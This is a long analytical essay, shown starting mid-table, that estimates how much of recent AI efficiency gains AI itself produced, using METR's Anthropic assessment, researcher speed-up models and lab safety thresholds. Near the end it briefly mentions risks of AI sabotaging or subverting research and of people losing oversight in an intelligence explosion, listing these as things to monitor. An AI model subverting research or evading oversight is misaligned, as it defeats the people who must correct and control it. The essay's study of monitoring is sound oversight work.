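| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

With a low σ, researchers would move their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding extremely productive. With a high σ, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speed-up per hour would be enough. The two effects almost cancel. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than a few percent of their time on code. Anthropic could narrow the range further by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

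This agreement is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8. If the true increase in useful code was much smaller, the choice of σ would matter more.

#### How much of the code is useful

All the values in the table rest on the assumption that a line of code today is worth as much as one from before AI, and most objections to the estimate are about that assumption. Kwa first relaxes it by supposing that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, AI might make them 23 times as fast on the routine half but only 2.8 times as fast on the important half. The researcher's speed-up is then 2.5, and other plausible splits give 2.3 to 2.7.

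AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.83, near the middle of that range, leaves a 4.4-fold increase. This lowers the researcher's speed-up to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the increase, because output per person tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

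Some code also works but hardly matters. At METR, people now use AI to generate web interfaces for watching their agents, or to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. They would never have done either by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks the note doesn't take these problems seriously enough. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a speed-up of 1.6.

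Readers of the note also questioned the method's assumption that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, which implies that if they write a lot of code, the code must be valuable. But they may write it because it is fun, or because their colleagues can see it. Much of Anthropic's new code also goes into products such as Claude Code, where it may win customers without making research faster. One developer reported that agents let a team test many more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before. If research is like that, more code may not bring many more efficiency gains.

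After considering these objections, Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. This could be too low because it leaves out AI's help with other work. If AI made researchers even 1.3 times as productive at everything besides coding, the original estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.2. Still, 2.5 seems a little high, since each objection lowers the estimate and several could be true at once, but it is hard to avoid concluding that the speed-up is well above 1.

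### From faster researchers to faster gains

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. Suppose a project takes ten days, six days of the researcher's work and four days of running experiments on chips. If AI makes the researcher four times as fast, the project takes 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 days, so it is finished only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers can start other projects while they wait, but those projects need chips too.

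Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a formula for this:

pace of research = researcher speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If researchers did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, but had the same chips, research would be about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that research on algorithms produces only two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

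Anthropic drew a much more modest conclusion from the same poll. In its system card, it accepts the fourfold productivity gain as consistent with its own experience but puts the speed-up of overall progress below 2. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research thinks a gain of about 5.3-fold would be enough, and by its formula a 40-fold gain would make progress more than five times as fast. It also cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which doubling would take a gain of about 8-fold.

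The disagreement is about the exponent on researcher speed. For a 40-fold speed-up to only double progress, the exponent would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and at 0.3, doubling progress would require a 21-fold speed-up. Anthropic's claim is therefore less extreme than it looks. But there is little evidence for either number, because Anthropic has not published how it estimated the relationship and Redwood Research presents its own exponent as a judgement.

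Anthropic and Redwood Research may not be talking about the same quantity. Redwood doubts that Anthropic's staff were really four times as fast at everything, and guesses that the true figure for Mythos Preview was about 1.55. If the staff poll mostly captured impressions, Anthropic may only mean that progress will have doubled by the time its staff answer "40". That would be a sensible way to read an unreliable poll, but it would make the poll almost useless for estimating what the company could have done without AI.

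The dispute matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of progress as a threshold for concern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August 2026 risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. All the estimates above are consistent with that description, since even an actual fourfold speed-up would not double overall progress under Redwood Research's formula.

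More chips can also speed up research without help from AI. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which under the same formula makes research 1.6 times as fast. A year's growth in computing power would then speed up research about as much as coding agents do in Kwa's central estimate.

#### What this implies for AI's credit

These estimates can be converted into but-for credit for efficiency gains. If research on algorithms goes S times as fast with AI as without it, the same year without AI would have produced only 1/S of the log gain, so AI's but-for credit is 1 − 1/S. The table uses Redwood Research's formula with computing power held constant, and does not account for the possibility that discoveries get harder to find as research speeds up.

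| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of algorithmic research | AI's but-for credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55× | 1.3× | 21% |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× | 40% |
| Kwa's Cobb-Douglas result | 2.83× | 1.8× | 44% |
| Anthropic's poll, at face value | 4× | 2.1× | 53% |

The exponent matters about as much as the speed-up. With Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up, the credit is 24% if the exponent is 0.3 and 47% if it is 0.7.

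Even if AI's but-for credit were accurately estimated at 40%, that wouldn't mean AI had discovered 40% of the gains. AI might still get no credit under the proposer rule. People's but-for credit would be close to 100% if agents could find almost nothing without them. In that case, AI's Shapley value would be about 20%, half of its but-for credit, or somewhat more if the agents could find some gains on their own.

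## Working back from the pace of progress to AI's part in it

Those percentages are all based on guesses about how much faster researchers work with AI. Another method starts from how fast a company's models improve. If they began to improve twice as fast at some date, AI's help with research is one possible cause. To estimate AI's share, one can score the models on a capability index, look for a date after which the scores rise faster, subtract the part of the extra pace that has other causes, and credit AI with the rest.

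METR used this method at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the company's acceleration. That would mean AI accounts for only about 40% of Anthropic's current progress and perhaps half of its efficiency gains. Several more ordinary causes could also explain the acceleration, and if one of them did, both figures would be far lower.

### From test scores to a slope

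A capability index puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how it built one for mathematics. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty gets it right half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model two units above, 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

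The scale becomes unreliable when the tests are too easy. A model four units above a question's difficulty is right 98.2% of the time, and one five units above is right 99.3% of the time. That one-unit difference in ability changes only about one answer in a hundred, so a few errors in the answer key could hide it.

To test whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores over time, from a single straight line to curves that bend steeply upwards. A flexible curve will always fit past scores well, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted scores it hadn't seen, mainly those from the next six months. If a line with a break predicts best, the acceleration is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it.

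The ratio doesn't depend on the units, but it assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at 170 as at 130, which the fitting doesn't guarantee.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

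The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in METR's baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the same scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would presumably make the 1.9 estimate too high. The other is that other developers tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic. Choosing one explanation over the other changes the estimate of AI's part in the progress by about 15 percentage points.

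Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to "most" of the staff who worked on it, so some may not have agreed. The restriction to well-specified tasks is easy to lose. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the vaguer claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

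Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports that the private version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters to the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

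#### Where the 80% comes from

Detecting an acceleration is easier than working out how much of it AI caused. METR attributed most of the acceleration it found to AI, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The public can't check any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version. The missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are very close to the denominator needed to calculate AI's share of efficiency gains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the reasons for crediting AI are missing too. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

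Even the missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people. It deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it has no confidence interval, and nobody else can recalculate it.

### What 80% of the acceleration comes to

Let the old pace of progress be 1 and the new pace be A, and let s be the part of the extra pace that AI caused. Then:

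AI's part of current progress = s × (A − 1) ÷ A

With METR's figures, A is 2 and s is 0.8. AI supplies 0.8 of the total pace of 2, or 40%. The other 60% is Anthropic's old pace of 1 plus 0.2 from new causes other than AI. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

| Acceleration | Where it comes from | AI caused 50% of it | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
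|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest alternative analysis | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| 1.9× | Main estimate | 24% | 38% | 47% |
| 2× | METR's overall judgement | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 2.9× | Highest alternative analysis | 33% | 52% | 66% |

Even if AI had caused the entire doubling in pace, it would account for only half of current progress. To account for 80%, it would have to cause an entire fivefold acceleration.

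The 40% also applies only to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year. If AI's part of the extra pace had grown evenly from 20% to 80% over the year, it would have averaged 50%, and AI would have supplied 25% of the year's progress. METR's remark about late 2025 suggests something like this happened, though the 20% is invented. A company that wants a share for a whole year should use the average.

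A different simplification makes the 40% too low. The formula assumes AI contributed nothing to the old pace, but Claude Code had been out for eight months by October 2025. If AI was already supplying a tenth of the old pace, its total would be 0.9 of 2, or 45%. The 40% would also be too low if discoveries are getting harder to find, because people alone would no longer have kept up the old pace.

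All of these figures measure but-for credit, which doesn't depend on who had the ideas. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Under the proposer rule, AI's share at Anthropic could therefore be far below 40%.

### Taking out the growth in computing

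Anthropic's models improve partly because the company trains them with more computation every year. Buying more chips isn't a discovery, so the improvement that comes from it doesn't count as an efficiency gain. Leaving it out of the total makes AI's share larger.

Cotra treats capability as training computation multiplied by "compute multipliers", Anthropic's name for improvements in algorithms and architectures. On a logarithmic scale the two add up. Suppose the index rises in step with that sum, and that growing computation supplied a fraction k of the old pace. METR ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause of the acceleration, so assume that it still supplies the same amount, k. Out of a new pace of 2, efficiency gains then supply 2 − k. If AI affects progress only through efficiency:

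AI's share of efficiency gains = 0.8 ÷ (2 − k)

| Computing's part of the old pace (k) | Efficiency gains before | Efficiency gains now | Increase | AI's share of efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2× | 40% |
| One third | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.5× | 48% |
| One half | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3× | 53% |

Cotra thinks efficiency would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, which matches the last two rows. Redwood Research's assumption that algorithms produce two-thirds of progress gives the middle row. So 48 to 53% is a reasonable range if METR is right about everything else. If the true acceleration is 1.4, the range drops to 30 to 36%.

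These results are a little higher than the 40% that followed from Kwa's estimate of researchers' speed. For them to be right, AI would have to about double the pace of efficiency gains. If experiments and human labour matter equally, as Cotra assumes, researchers would have to work about four times as fast, while Kwa's estimate was 2.5 times. The gap is modest given how uncertain both calculations are, and AI models improved between Kwa's note in July and METR's assessment in the autumn.

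The weakness here is that "efficiency gains" includes everything except training computation. A model that thinks for longer before answering will often score higher, but each answer also costs more, so this isn't an efficiency gain. Hiring more researchers or buying more data can also raise the pace. AI's 0.8 might include some of these things too, for instance if agents mostly helped to build new training tasks. An index doesn't show whether a company got the same result for less money or spent more to get a better one.

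### The acceleration of 2024

The best reason to doubt the 80% is that a very similar acceleration happened when AI could hardly have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code came out. METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, began to grow 40% faster that October.

Applying METR's 80% to the 2024 acceleration would imply that AI supplied 38% of progress at the time, which nobody believes. That conclusion would be wrong even with an accurately measured slope, because the slope doesn't show what caused it. The result therefore depends on how well the analyst can rule out other explanations.

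For 2024 the most likely explanation is reasoning models, which write out a chain of steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Epoch AI found that from September 2024 the top score on the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. In its later study, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

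The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of coding tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. It also warns that the other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's conclusion about Anthropic is limited to much the same kind of task.

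#### The same speed-up, a year later?

The reasoning-model explanation might also apply to Anthropic's acceleration. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models, which overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, and it was about the same size. If large-scale reinforcement learning doubled OpenAI's pace, it may have doubled Anthropic's when Anthropic caught up.

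This is a strong argument, and it fits METR's own view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. For METR to be right, those other causes must have faded since then, while AI's contribution grew enough to replace them and keep the pace at about double. This is plausible, though it may sound too convenient. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same trend, reports that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027. A company can raise its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total computing budget only while that spending is a small part of the budget, so the boost ends once it becomes a large part. AI's help with research could have replaced that boost at about that time.

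Evidence for such a handover would have to come from inside the company, though future scores may help a little. Anthropic's pace should level off or fall if reinforcement learning caused the break, but keep rising as the models get better at research if AI caused it. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports that in December Anthropic disclosed an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Another reader calculated that this score was on trend, which for now is compatible with both explanations.

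### One large jump

A single unusually good model can make progress look as if it has sped up. METR's graph shows AECI rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year before then. Suppose the pace had stayed at 15, but one model halfway through the year brought a one-off jump of 9 points. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 28.5 points a year.

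Anthropic released a model, Mythos, that could have caused such a jump, because it belongs to a new family of models larger than Opus, the company's previous top family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the pace of progress. The unreleased models that METR included don't fit this explanation, because their scores kept climbing quickly after the jump.

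A combination of a jump and a steeper slope is harder to rule out. dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the scores quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). If AI is credited with 80% of the extra pace, its share of the continuing progress would then be 31% instead of 40%, and the jump would need a separate explanation.

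A larger training run is the obvious alternative explanation for faster progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that developers would increase training computation substantially in 2026 and get large returns from it. METR's denial carries some weight because METR saw Anthropic's figures on computation. But a company trains only a few very large models a year, so even steady growth in its computing power can appear to the public as a sudden jump. A rate of progress measured from shortly before the jump to shortly after it will be too high.

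#### Two years of research in one model

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. METR reported on November 24 that OpenAI's pre-training loss began to improve faster around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human work largely explains the speedup. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model from that March, code-named Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. After that, OpenAI could catch up on scale with a few larger runs in quick succession.

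The writer claims only that any explanation based on AI has to do better than this one, not that this one is true, and that seems right. It also raises a timing problem that applies to Anthropic. Scores rise when a company releases a model, possibly long after the discoveries behind it. If people found ten improvements in 2024 and 2025 and the company first used them all in 2026, the index would show an acceleration in 2026. An analyst who had ruled out computing power might then credit AI with discoveries that people made before the agents were any good. A register of improvements would avoid this mistake.

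### Google's steady line

Google looked for the same acceleration in its own research and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", according to its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

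The finding for Anthropic differs, even though the two companies had reported similar shares of AI-written code that spring. If both findings about pace are correct, either the share of AI-written code has little to do with acceleration or something other than coding agents sped Anthropic up. Anthropic may also have had better agents, or used them more for research and less for products.

METR's method would give AI no credit for Google's steady progress, because an acceleration of 1 means the pace has not increased. But AlphaEvolve has produced savings in Gemini's training and in Google's data centres. The pace can stay steady despite AI's contribution if AI replaced work that people would have done equally well, or if discoveries are getting harder to find and AI is making up for it. If Google's pace would have fallen from 1 to 0.8 without AI, AI's but-for credit is 20% even though the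 pace stayed the same.

The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on November 29. His remark may be consistent with the October report, because AI can be a major factor in gains that arrive at the usual pace. A company can also release models more often without making more progress per year, which is why Epoch AI interpolates between releases in some of its tests. It is also possible that Google sped up during the autumn. But a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a section of a safety report, and neither includes an estimate of AI's part.

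The scores may be a poor guide to what models can do in a laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task length that index scores imply with the length of real research tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80%, the implied length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. Some gap is expected, because real tasks are messier than test questions. But if scores are rising faster than models' ability to do useful work, part of a measured acceleration could be improvement only at taking tests.

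### Tracing advances to people or to AI

A company could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking whether people or AI models made the advances behind a model that scores above the trend. Anthropic's 2026 system cards would be a natural place to report this, but the figures Mowshowitz cites from them are overall speed-ups, at least 1.5-fold in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7-fold in the card for a Haiku model. Like METR's 1.9, these are estimates of the pace of progress and don't attribute any single improvement to a person or a model.

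The Mythos Preview card went further by following up on staff claims about the model's own discoveries. But this checked the most exciting claims, which is different from listing the changes that made Mythos Preview better than Opus and identifying where each came from.

That list wouldn't have to be long. If a few changes account for most of the improvement in a new model, Anthropic could ask an evaluator such as METR to trace the origins of the ten largest and publish only the share that came from AI, without naming the changes. This would protect the secrets that Anthropic cited when it removed METR's evidence. It would also help decide between the explanations for the 2026 acceleration, since ten discoveries made by humans in 2024 could produce the same line on a graph as ten made by agents last spring.

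## Whether the share could serve as an early warning for governments

AI's share of efficiency gains would be a useful early warning for governments only if it met four conditions. It would have to rise before AI development becomes too fast to manage. A share of 30% would have to mean roughly the same thing at different companies. Companies shouldn't be able to change the share just by relabelling who found what, and someone outside the company would have to be able to check it. The share can meet the first condition, but one common version of it would probably have failed it at Anthropic in 2026. The share could meet the other three only if governments set standard definitions and someone independent could see the companies' records.

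In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worry that AI could compress years of AI progress into months. Society would then have less time to prepare for threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, and people could lose the ability to oversee AI research. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, so a warning is much more useful before the pace doubles than after.

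### When the share would rise first

Suppose a company's researchers find efficiency gains at a constant pace, and its AI agents find additional ones that people would have missed. If AI's share of the gains is s, gains arrive 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast as they would without AI. A 10% share multiplies the pace by 1.11, a 20% share by 1.25 and a 50% share by 2.

In this case the share gives an early warning, because small accelerations are hard to detect. METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so a true acceleration of 1.2 could easily go unnoticed. A register of improvements would show it as a share of 17%. If the agents' discoveries then doubled every six months, they would match people's discoveries, and so double the pace of improvement, about 14 months later. If they doubled every three months, the government would have seven months' warning.

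The alarm would be false if the agents only replaced engineers. A missed alarm is worse. The proposer rule could cause one because it gives AI no credit for speeding up the work of people who still come up with all the ideas. According to Brinsa, a researcher at Anthropic told METR that staff now test many more ideas with AI's help, including some they would once have dropped because coding them took too long.

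METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, even though AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions on its own. AI's share under the proposer rule could have stayed near zero throughout this speedup.

But-for credit would have risen, but Anthropic's estimates of it came from the acceleration itself, so they couldn't have provided an earlier warning. Credit by stage looks like the best compromise. AI would get credit for building and testing as soon as agents took over that work, without waiting for a new model's scores. This rule would cause more false alarms, since agents may take over work without finding any more gains than people did. For an early warning, false alarms are probably better than late ones.

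### Why a high share may not lead to acceleration

Even a high share doesn't show that AI progress will keep speeding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this as a loop. Better efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds further efficiency gains. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Progress keeps accelerating, even with fixed staff and chips, if:

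return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term, the return to research, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort have both grown threefold a year, so this term is 1. It estimates the third term at 6.5, meaning that a log gain of 1 in efficiency adds 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. The second term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% or so more productive.

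The best models gained 16 points between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive in that time, as their poll suggested, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, well below 1. The paper calls this a rough calculation and says the return per point has been rising.

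The result depends heavily on the total efficiency gain, which is uncertain and is also the denominator of AI's share. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still only threefold, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1. Each point would then have to be worth only about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. If researchers were 2.5 times as fast, which is Kwa's lower estimate, each point is worth less than 6%, which isn't enough under either assumption about efficiency growth.

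This condition does not include AI's share of gains, so a share of 50% is compatible with either a loop that fades or one that speeds up. The share is still some evidence about the second term, because models that find more of the gains are presumably making research more productive. To know what a rising share means, a government would also need the yearly efficiency gain and the growth in the staff and computing behind it.

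#### Diminishing returns and limited computing

Discoveries usually get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites studies, including a 2025 report for Forethought by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, as finding that past algorithmic progress doesn't sustain an acceleration by itself. Sustaining one would also require another feedback loop, such as AI doing the research.

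Chan and colleagues are more worried about what happens once AI does all the research. They use a number, r, to compare how fast the AI workforce grows with how fast improvements become harder to find. Progress fades if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These estimates come from limited data on human research, and r might not stay that high.

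AI's share could also be high while progress stays slow if computing power is scarce. Agents may propose thousands of changes, but a company can test only as many as its chips allow. Limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more computation as training runs grow, but nobody knows whether they do. A company short of chips could make only a few gains, and AI might still find most of them.

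#### A share of 100% with almost no progress

AI may also be good at improving only one part of the work. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of compute, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that only people can improve. AI halves the compute needed for its part every year, while people find no improvements. The total falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, and can never fall below 50. The yearly gains are 1.33×, 1.2× and 1.11×. AI's share of these gains is 100% every year, even as progress slows toward a stop.

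*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A low ceiling on further gains can also make an acceleration temporary. If kernels already use 50% of what the chips can do, all future kernel improvements together can at most double their speed.

AI's best-documented discoveries are in kernels and scheduling, so an early rise in the share may well come from gains with limited room for further improvement. Governments should therefore see separate figures for AI's share of algorithmic gains and its share of infrastructure gains. A rise in the algorithmic share from 5% to 20% would be concerning even if the infrastructure share stayed flat.

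### The thresholds companies already use

AI companies have already written warning thresholds into their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra paraphrases it, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing or other inputs.

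OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each had two thresholds of this kind in their 2025 versions:

| Framework | Threshold, in brief | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Pace, with a test of the cause |
| OpenAI, 2025, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Productivity |
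| OpenAI, 2025, "Critical" | AI outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Autonomy or pace |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, acceleration | Use of AI makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, 2025, automation | AI can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Autonomy |

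None of them is a threshold for AI's share of gains. Anthropic's second condition comes closest, because deciding whether AI caused a doubling requires deciding how much AI contributed. A register would be good evidence of how much it contributed, especially if the register showed that people had made most of the recent discoveries years earlier.

A threshold for the pace of research gives little warning of an acceleration, because a company crosses it only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic partly avoids this problem because its threshold also covers a doubling that it expects. A threshold for autonomy could miss an acceleration entirely, since AI could double the pace of research while people still run every project.

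Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) says it clarified the definition of its AI research threshold in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the definitions in the August report were more detailed than the earlier ones. More detail is useful, but a government can't compare two years if the definition changed between them.

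The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic used to promise to stop training a model at a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It has since replaced that promise with more flexible responses. The change matters beyond Anthropic because frameworks like its own have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

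### How Anthropic's threshold worked in practice

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but it also had other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

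METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey as weak and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all the research itself. A government would make the same mistake if it were reassured by a low share under the proposer rule. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that could indicate progress earlier.

In its next report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the report, points out that Anthropic's data showed capabilities growing at an increasing pace, even though the company said its definition of a doubling had not been met.

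The private version put the speed-up just below two, but with less certainty. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose own figure was 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by that date. At about the same time, Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it.

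Sixteen weeks passed between July 15 and METR's review, which is a long delay for an early warning. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks.

The dispute over 1.97 and 2 also shows the trouble with a single cut-off. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its share of current progress is 39% at a pace of 1.97 and 40% at a pace of 2, which isn't an important difference. Regular estimates with ranges would be more useful to a government than a yes or no. But publishing a share instead of a pace wouldn't have solved the main problem in August, which was that the public saw a more confident summary than the private evidence supported.

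### GovAI's fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues' March 2026 proposal from GovAI takes a broader approach. It sorts its fourteen metrics into four groups by how a company would collect them:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's results on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly gains in computing efficiency |
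| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; how the company uses its computing power; computing's part of research spending; what AI may do without human approval |

The metrics are meant to show how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. Chan and colleagues describe the last in terms of an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work than people can check, or narrow it by giving researchers more time for checking.

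No single metric is perfect, so it is better to read several together. If AI plays a larger part in high-stakes decisions and its work also contains more defects, that is much more worrying than either change alone.

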